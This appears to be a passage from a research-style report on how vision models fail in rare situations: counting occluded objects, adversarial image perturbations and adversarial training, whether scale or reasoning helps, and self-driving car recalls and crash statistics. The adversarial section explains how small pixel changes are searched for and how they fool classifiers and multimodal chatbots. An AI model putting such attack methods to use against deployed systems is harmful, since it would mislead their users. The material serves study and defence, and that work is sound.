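The models could usually identify the pattern. With the box in place, GPT-4o chose correctly between rectangle, triangle and circle 79% of the time. When counting, it favoured totals such as 8, 9, 10 and 12, which people often use for groups. When evidence is missing, a model apparently falls back on what is common, much as GPT-4 did when it decoded rare ciphers into likely sentences.

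### Training a counter on hidden objects

*Beyond Visible Evidence* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2025) extends CountGD to count hidden objects. The new version, CountOCC, first estimates which areas of the picture are covered. CountGD's internal representation of those areas describes whatever is in front, such as a box, so CountOCC replaces it with a prediction based on the visible surroundings and a description of the objects to count. It is trained on pictures with a patch added to each, and learns to predict the internal representation of the unpatched picture without having to draw the missing objects.

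Arib and colleagues also trained the original CountGD, without the new parts, on the same pictures. This separates the benefit of the training from the benefit of the design. The table shows how many objects each version's count was off by on average.

| Test pictures | CountGD | CountGD trained with hidden objects | CountOCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of object | 14.4 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| Parked cars from above | 9.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
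| *CAPTURE* photographs | 15.0 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Street scenes | 31.8 | 14.3 | 10.7 |

CountGD had never been trained to count hidden objects, and much of its weakness went away once it was. On the last three tests, this training alone accounts for 68% to 84% of the improvement. The street scenes are the most realistic of the four tests because the cars and pedestrians hide one another, without added patches.

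CountOCC is still off by more than ten objects on three of the tests. You also can't compare it with GPT-4o on the *CAPTURE* photographs, because the two studies ran the test differently. Pothiraj and colleagues measured an error of 10.3% for the ordinary CountGD on a subset of the photographs, while Arib and colleagues measured 37.7% for the same model on their version.

### Hidden cubes and the models of 2026

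*StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on drawings of towers made of cubes. The models had to count all the cubes, including those that hold up others. If the top of a column is visible at a height of three cubes, the column must contain three cubes, even if another column hides the lower two. GPT-5.5 got 33.3% of 300 towers exactly right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 18.7%. Thirty adults averaged 68.8% on 20 towers.

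The models' poor results don't necessarily show that they fail to understand hidden objects. Lin switched off reasoning in both models and had them reply with just a number, while people could take as long as they liked. GPT-5.5 also received the pictures at low detail. The models did even worse (28.3% and 7.3%) at counting connected groups of grey squares in a grid, where nothing was hidden, so they may simply be bad at counting complicated things at a glance.

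Some towers may also be ambiguous, because a tall column in this type of drawing can completely hide a short one behind it. Lin describes no step that removes such towers.

In a smaller run with 30 towers, Lin also asked for a derivation and an explanation. The scores stayed about the same, at 30.0% and 16.7%, and the derivations often left out the hidden cubes. Because Lin asked for the answer first, this run is also weak evidence of what the models could do if they reasoned before answering.

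The strongest models of late 2026 do much better on at least some related tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including overlapping shapes, folded paper and views of three-dimensional objects. Each kind came in a standard version and one labelled out-of-distribution:

| Model | Standard | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% |
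| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% |

Two other recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Grok 4.6, did far worse, each solving only about 30% of the standard puzzles and less than 15% of the others. The label may not fit these models, because outsiders don't know what they trained on. But every model was less accurate on the other puzzles, and the weaker models lost a larger share of their accuracy. These averages cover many skills, and only a few of the puzzles involve anything hidden.

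Humanity's First Exam provides more direct evidence. Hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of failures, though most of those objects were partly visible. A test of completely hidden objects on the best current models, with reasoning switched on, would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

### Why scale may help less with hidden objects

Much of what follows is conjecture. A chair is still visible from an unusual angle, and the web contains many photographs of chairs taken from such angles. A larger training set includes more of these photographs, and a larger model has more capacity to learn from them. Captions usually name the chair whatever its orientation, so training rewards the model for recognising it.

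Training on captions probably rewards inference about hidden things much less. Someone who posts a photo of a half-covered tray of bread rolls is unlikely to say how many rolls are under the cloth. If so, a model could train on billions more captioned images and get little practice at the task. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the feature would be strong but the task would be too rare for the model to learn it. CountGD improved with practice, which fits this explanation, but it is a small specialised program and may be a poor guide to GPT-6.

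Reasoning could make up for the missing practice once a model knows where the 14 visible cups are, because finding the other six is then a matter of arithmetic, which current models do very well. GPT-4o's errors fell by more than a third when it received the coordinates of the visible objects. The obstacle may therefore be getting accurate positions from the picture. More reasoning may not help with that, since it barely helped models count objects in pictures in Humanity's First Exam.

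None of the occlusion tests compares models of different sizes from the same family. The four models in *CAPTURE* come from four developers, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o, the best of them. Scale may therefore help with hidden objects as much as it did with odd angles. In 2019, after all, Hendrycks and colleagues had good experimental reasons to think that more data would barely help with ImageNet-A.

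## Why do tiny chosen changes to an image fool a model?

Tiny changes fool a model when they all push its answer in the same direction. Each change may be too small to see, but an image consists of so many numbers that the changes together can have a large effect. Making models bigger has done little to prevent this. Training on altered images helps much more, but even the best models trained this way fail on about a quarter of the images in the most common test.

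### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. An ordinary file allows 256 brightness levels for each number. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step is 1/255. An adversarial perturbation is a set of changes δ, one for each number, that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with every change between −ε and +ε

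Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and f(x + δ) is the model's answer for the image after the change δ. L is the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct label less probability, and ε is the limit on the size of δ. The most common test sets ε at 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and ship.

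A model's measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for changes that fool it. Finding the worst change is usually infeasible for a large network, so a better search can lower a published figure but not raise it. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four search methods, and invites outsiders to find errors that AutoAttack missed. Its makers count more than 3,000 papers on the subject and say it is unclear which of the proposed defences work.

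### Many small pushes in one direction

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fooled small digit networks, and the same search also worked on photographs. They used it to make AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

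The changes also fooled other networks. When Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network, a smaller network misread 20% of them, although larger random noise caused it no errors. Some changes fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so the cause couldn't just be a quirk of one training run.

Early explanations blamed the complicated, highly curved functions that deep networks compute. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was almost the opposite. A linear classifier, about the simplest model there is, has the same weakness. It multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results:

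score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that a positive score means "cat". To lower the score as much as possible, reduce every number that has a positive weight by ε and raise every number that has a negative weight by ε. If the weights have an average size of m, the score falls by:

ε × m × n

If you choose the direction of each change at random instead, most of the effects cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is only ε × m × √n. The table shows both shifts for changes of one brightness step (ε = 1/255) and weights of size 0.01.

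| Image | Numbers in the image | Shift from chosen changes | Typical shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 |

If the larger image starts with a score of 3, random changes leave the score at almost exactly 3, while the chosen changes lower it to −2.9, so the model no longer classifies the image as a cat. A real model may use smaller weights for larger images, so the shift may grow less steeply than in the table. Even then, the chosen changes have √n times the effect of random ones, or 388 times for the larger image.

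Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, even though the networks as a whole aren't linear. To test whether this makes networks easy to fool, they treated each one as if it were linear around a given image and calculated the changes in a single step. A well-known network gave a photograph of a panda the wrong label after changes no larger than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. On handwritten digits, with a much larger limit of 0.25, one network misread 89.4% of the altered images, which people could still read easily, and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers.

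### What errors in random noise reveal

The linear argument explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why almost every image has an error so close to it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) linked these errors to the occasional mistakes a model makes on noisy images.

Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and make many copies, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. Suppose that the model misreads 1% of the copies. At least half of the copies then lie within about 0.23 of an error. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The reasoning goes like this:

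1. Each of the 150,528 numbers adds about 0.1² to the squared length of the noise. The total is about 1,505, so the noise has a length of about 39.
2. Suppose first that the model is linear, so that all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.1 whatever the number of pixels. On a bell curve, 1% of cases lie more than 2.33 standard deviations out on one side. The boundary must therefore be 0.233 away from the original photograph.
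3. Half of the copies have moved towards the boundary, and some of these have crossed it. All of that half are therefore at most 0.233 from an error.
4. Real models have boundaries of other shapes. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that this can't help. Of all regions that contain 1% of the noisy copies, a region with a flat boundary is the farthest from a typical copy. With any other shape, at least half of the copies are still within 0.233 of an error.

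The noise is about 167 times as long as the change that makes the model get a typical noisy copy wrong. That change is as long as one that alters about 3,500 of the image's 150,528 numbers by one brightness step each.

The same formula shows that lowering the error rate helps little. Half of the noisy copies fall within the median distance in the table.

| Share of noisy copies misread | Largest possible median distance to an error |
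|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

If a model cut its error rate on noisy images from 1% to one in a billion, the maximum possible distance from the original image to the nearest error would grow only 2.6 times.

The theorem applies to noisy copies and doesn't give the distance from the original photograph to the nearest error. For a linear model, that distance is also 0.233. Ford and colleagues measured it for several neural networks and found that it was close to the linear prediction for most images. In one example, a network misread 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The linear formula predicted that the nearest image labelled "poodle" would be 0.246 from the original, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for an image with any wrong label found one much closer, at 0.024.

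The link had at least one exception, a digit network that learned to resist small chosen changes without getting better at reading noisy digits. The link is also of limited practical use, because high accuracy on noisy images is itself hard to achieve. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with strong noise, it got 99.9% of the noisy training images right but only 77.5% of new ones.

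### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed a rival explanation, that models learn whatever patterns predict the label, including some too faint for people to notice. For example, a fine texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A model that uses this texture will classify ordinary photographs more accurately, but a tiny change to the pixels can erase it or replace it with one typical of dogs.

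For a choice between two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any measurement f(x) of the image, scaled to average zero. They then distinguish:

- a useful feature, for which the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- a robust feature, for which that average stays above zero even after the worst allowed change to each image.

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and fragile. To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which nothing else could help:

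1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image very slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat". To a person, it looks like a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on nothing but such images, and test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

The new class was random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, so that, for instance, every dog became a cat. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on normal photographs.

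| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is more surprising, because a network that had learned from the visible shapes would call every normal dog a cat. The networks had learned from the tiny changes instead, and what they learned worked on unaltered photographs.

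This could also explain why changes made for one network fool others. Networks trained on similar photographs probably learn many of the same fragile features. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the altered images were also most easily fooled by changes made for another network.

Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that the alterations could have leaked a little visible information about the new class, which could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Such leakage can't explain the result for the fixed rule, where a network relying on the visible shapes would give the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran showed a more serious limit by constructing perturbations that don't carry over to other networks and that teach a new network nothing useful. Some adversarial errors are therefore plain mistakes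 rather than responses to useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features may not be the only cause.

Their account is compatible with Ford and colleagues' result, which shows how close the errors must be at a given error rate but not why a network makes them. Their account also suggests that more ordinary training data won't solve the problem. If a faint texture helps to tell cats from dogs, training on more photographs would tend to reinforce the model's use of it. Ilyas and colleagues expect the weakness to remain unless training explicitly discourages the use of such features.

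### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does this by lowering the average loss on the worst version of each image, rather than on the image as it is:

minimise over θ: the average over all images of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters. The maximum inside the brackets is the adversarial perturbation defined earlier, so every training step contains a search. In a common version, the program starts from a small random change, adjusts it ten times to raise the loss, and trims it to the size limit each time. Only then does it update the parameters, to lower the loss on the altered image. The next search has to deal with the improved model.

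Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training, with a one-step search for harmful changes, which cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise to the training images instead left the error rate at 86% or more, presumably because random changes rarely point in a harmful direction. By 2019 there were hundreds of papers on defences, but Ford and colleagues knew of only one method, adversarial training, whose benefit a third party had confirmed.

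With ten adjustments per image, the search makes each step of this training take about nine times as much computation as usual. Versions that use less computation are less robust and can fail altogether. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, a small network did not collapse in any of its four runs and reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10.

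### A scaling law for robust accuracy

If adversarial training works, perhaps it only needs more scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used artificial ones from seven image generators of varying quality. They fitted the loss on altered images with a formula of the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law for language models:

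L = E′ + A/N^α + B′/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E′ and B′ depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. More realistic images lower E′, the loss that remains however large N and D become.

According to the law, the best earlier model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a model with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run, on 500 million images, produced a model with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

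The forecast for further scaling was that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited artificial images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The 74% model had needed a little over 10^21, so the forecast extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten, and the exact figure is unreliable. It also assumes that the training method stays the same. But the estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor for scale alone to be a practical solution.

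### When the altered image no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust accuracy stops at 90% because some of the changes, though within the size limit, actually turn the picture into something else. On an image of only 32 by 32 pixels, shifting every pixel value by 3% can blur a horse's legs or add the outline of another animal.

To check, they showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered test images (out of 10,000) that their best model had misread. They counted an image as valid if at least two of these four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model.

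The people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they had also named all 7,371 images that the model got right, their overall score would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is suggestive, but nobody tested them on those 7,371 images, and three researchers who work on the problem are a very small sample. The search also aimed to fool the model, not the people, so the score doesn't measure human robustness.

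| | All altered images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images account for about 7 of the model's 26 percentage points of error. The other 19 points come from pictures that people could still recognise, so most of the error is a real failure of the model.

The share of altered images whose labels are no longer right may well grow as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that changes which fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. If faint textures don't affect a model, an attack has to alter the visible shapes, and eventually the image shows a different animal. Past that point, a higher score would mean that the model matched more of these wrong labels.

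### The best robust models and what they cost

Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28%, less than two percentage points above Bartoldson and colleagues' result, and none of the CIFAR-10 models was newer than 2024.

Larger photographs are a better test of whether scale helps. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, describes AdvXL, a model with about a billion parameters. Its developers applied adversarial training to about 5 billion examples and reached a robust accuracy of 71% on ImageNet, more than ten points above earlier work. The changes to the images were limited to 4/255, half the limit in the CIFAR-10 test, so the two figures aren't comparable.

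| Test | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, limit 4/255 | 91.0% | 83.9% | 71% |

Scale clearly helps when combined with adversarial training. Without that training, Zaremba and colleagues see little or no benefit from larger training runs. They quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said of the field in 2024 that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". He was exaggerating, since the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 66% in early 2021 to 75%, but ordinary models classify the same pictures almost perfectly without alterations.

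Robustness also makes models worse at ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of this difference comes from the network's design, but when Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same design, the average gap was still 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Adversarial training therefore raises the average-case error in exchange for protection that somebody who expects no attacks may never need.

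Adversarial training can make a model better at some rare inputs but worse at others. Ford and colleagues found that it made a CIFAR-10 network better at classifying blurred and noisy pictures but much worse at classifying pictures with severely altered contrast, where its accuracy was 55%, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

### Does more reasoning help?

Chatbots that accept images can reason in text before they answer, which an ordinary image classifier can't. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this protects a version of OpenAI's o1 model. They used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool a group of image models, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its full range. The changes weren't made for o1, but they fooled it 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest reasoning effort reported.

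In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) investigated why these changes fool models by giving the same photographs to five open models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Two of the models, FARE and Delta2, are versions of LLaVA with light and heavy adversarial training respectively. The other three had no adversarial training.

| Model | Original photos, no reasoning | Original photos, reasoning | Altered photos, no reasoning | Altered photos, reasoning |
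|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two large models chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so you can only compare scores within a row. With reasoning, Llama lost 41 points on the altered photographs and Qwen almost 50, so having 90 billion and 72 billion parameters didn't offer them much protection. Delta2 lost nothing, but it was less accurate than LLaVA on the originals. The changes were also made for other models, and a search aimed at Delta2 itself would be a harder test.

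McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps on altered images only if the model is already somewhat robust. Their results on these 200 photographs are weaker evidence for a sharp divide between robust and other models than that conclusion suggests. Reasoning added 9.5 points for FARE and 11 for Delta2, the more robust models, and both gains passed a strict test of statistical significance. The gains of 6.5 points for LLaVA and 5 for Qwen narrowly failed the same test.

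A further experiment supports the conclusion more directly. Researchers varied how much text InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, wrote before answering, with 30 runs at each setting. Thousands of words of reasoning hardly helped. After they gave adversarial training to the part of the model that processes images, the same amount of reasoning brought significant gains. On an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and described it as missing, and its answer was wrong.

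Another test separated seeing from reasoning by having several models describe the altered photographs in words and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose a label from the description alone. LLaVA described a photo of an American coot, a water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. Delta2 described the same photo as a black bird that might be a duck, and Claude chose another bird at low effort and the coot at high effort. Over the whole set, more reasoning didn't raise Claude's accuracy when it worked from LLaVA's descriptions. Kelly and colleagues found the same limit on the unaltered pictures of Humanity's First Exam.

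Newer models cope fairly well with random changes. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), four multimodal reasoning models kept 88–98% of their correct answers after random pixel changes. This is little evidence of how they would handle chosen changes. If Ford and colleagues' argument carries over to these models, losing even 2% of answers to random changes means that much smaller chosen changes could cause as many errors. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so their robust accuracy on images remains an open question.

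## What do self-driving cars show about rare situations?

Official reports on self-driving cars describe many rare failures, including several recent ones, in which the car detected the hazard and then did the wrong thing. Driving errors are unusually well documented because two American federal agencies publish their investigations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, which for driverless cars usually mean software updates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

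Self-driving software has to work out what is around the car (perception), estimate where each thing will go next (prediction), and choose what the car should do (planning).

### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

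| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between "vehicle" and "other" | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software's predictions depended on how it labelled her, and each time it changed the label, it stopped using its record of where she had been. That record would have shown something moving steadily across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. KPBS (2019) quotes the NTSB's explanation: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

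When the software finally predicted a collision, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to prevent hard braking at false alarms. According to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019), Uber also hadn't designed the car to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The sensors worked, but classification and prediction failed. Someone walking a bicycle across a road isn't especially rare, and people had crossed at that spot before, but the designers hadn't accounted for this situation.

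The person in the driver's seat should have intervened, but Tempe police found that she had been watching a television show. According to Streetsblog SF (2019), Uber had cut its test drivers from two per car to one five months before the crash, and went back to two afterward. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

### Cars that detected the hazard and drove on

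American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the error to an interaction between two parts of the software:

1. An older feature moved the car out of the way if it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus.
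2. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.
3. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way.

Perception was correct here, but prediction was wrong and planning put the wrong rule first. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. By November 17 it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way.

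This error first appeared after the update, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain it. Waymo presumably meant the update to improve predictions in general, but it broke one uncommon case.

The problem continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, in January, when a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Human drivers in five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed it.

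In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the fix worked, because police don't catch every violation and schools close for the summer.

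The clearest planning error occurred on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but did not stop it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it kept them off faster roads when and where floods were likely, which avoids the situation but doesn't improve how the software handles it.

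Freeway construction zones seem to have caused errors of both perception and planning. On April 19, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By the end of June, Waymo had updated 3,871 cars to recognise these zones better, give them higher priority and slow down in them.

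That update didn't fix the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. In one case, a car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately holding up traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It then recalled 4,488 vehicles, its second recall over the problem, before it had finished a fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

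Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day, which you would not expect of seven human drivers. The cars run the same software, so if it consistently misreads a particular arrangement of cones, every car that reaches those cones may make the same mistake.

### A child behind a stopped car

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from between two vehicles, one of them a large SUV. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

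Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car reacted faster than a person could have. The collision was not a failure of perception, because the girl was hidden until she emerged.

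Whether anyone could have avoided the collision depends on when you start the clock. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so the distance the car needed to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph would have been enough to stop completely from:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

With the same warning and braking, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped just short of her, so only a little more caution might have been needed. This calculation is rough, because a slower car would also have arrived at a different moment.

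The car was within the speed limit at the point of impact, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. But it was drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough. An experienced driver might have inferred that a child could be hidden behind any of the stopped cars, and slowed down. That is the same kind of inference as counting cups behind a box, except that nobody can know the right answer in advance. The investigators have not yet published a conclusion.

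A different error with a hidden person led to another recall in November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and was in a collision after something hid the officer from view. The software probably dropped the instruction once the officer was out of sight. If so, this collision was easier to avoid than the one with the girl, because the car had already detected the officer and only needed to keep that information for a few seconds. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

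### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Incident reports can't tell you how safe a car is overall. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to travel to settle that. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would need this many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher:

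3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

Measuring the rate is much harder than putting a limit on it. If n deaths occur, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√n of the estimate. Getting that down to 20% takes 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Less serious events need far fewer miles because they are more common:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to match the human rate | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% |
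|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion.

These calculations also assume that the driving software stays the same. Waymo updates it regularly, and the school-bus fault shows that an update can introduce an error that earlier miles could not have revealed. Adding up all the miles as if one version had driven them therefore overstates the evidence for the current software, but restarting the count after every update would discard useful evidence, since most of the software carries over.

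### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles in five areas with nobody at the wheel. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer, and 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off, or 357 fewer. These figures imply roughly the following totals and rates:

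| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 1.6 | 0.29 |

Chance alone can't explain these differences. With three serious crashes, the 95% range for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be a reduction of 85%. The comparison depends on Waymo's estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same streets, but that estimate would have to be almost 20 times too high for there to be no advantage in serious crashes.

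An earlier study of 7.14 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. So the advantage has persisted as the distance has grown almost fortyfold, though the two studies counted different kinds of crash.

The driving record is still too short to show much about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Crashes with serious injuries are also too rare to compare within a single city. Waymo estimates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. At that rate, a driver would have about a 30% chance of having no such crashes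 over the same distance.

These statistics are consistent with the recalls because none of the school-bus or closed-lane incidents in the recall reports caused a collision, so they don't count toward the crash rate. A car can crash far less often than people do and still make mistakes an attentive person would hardly ever make, such as driving between cones into a construction zone, where it could endanger workers.

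### Testing the dangerous moments

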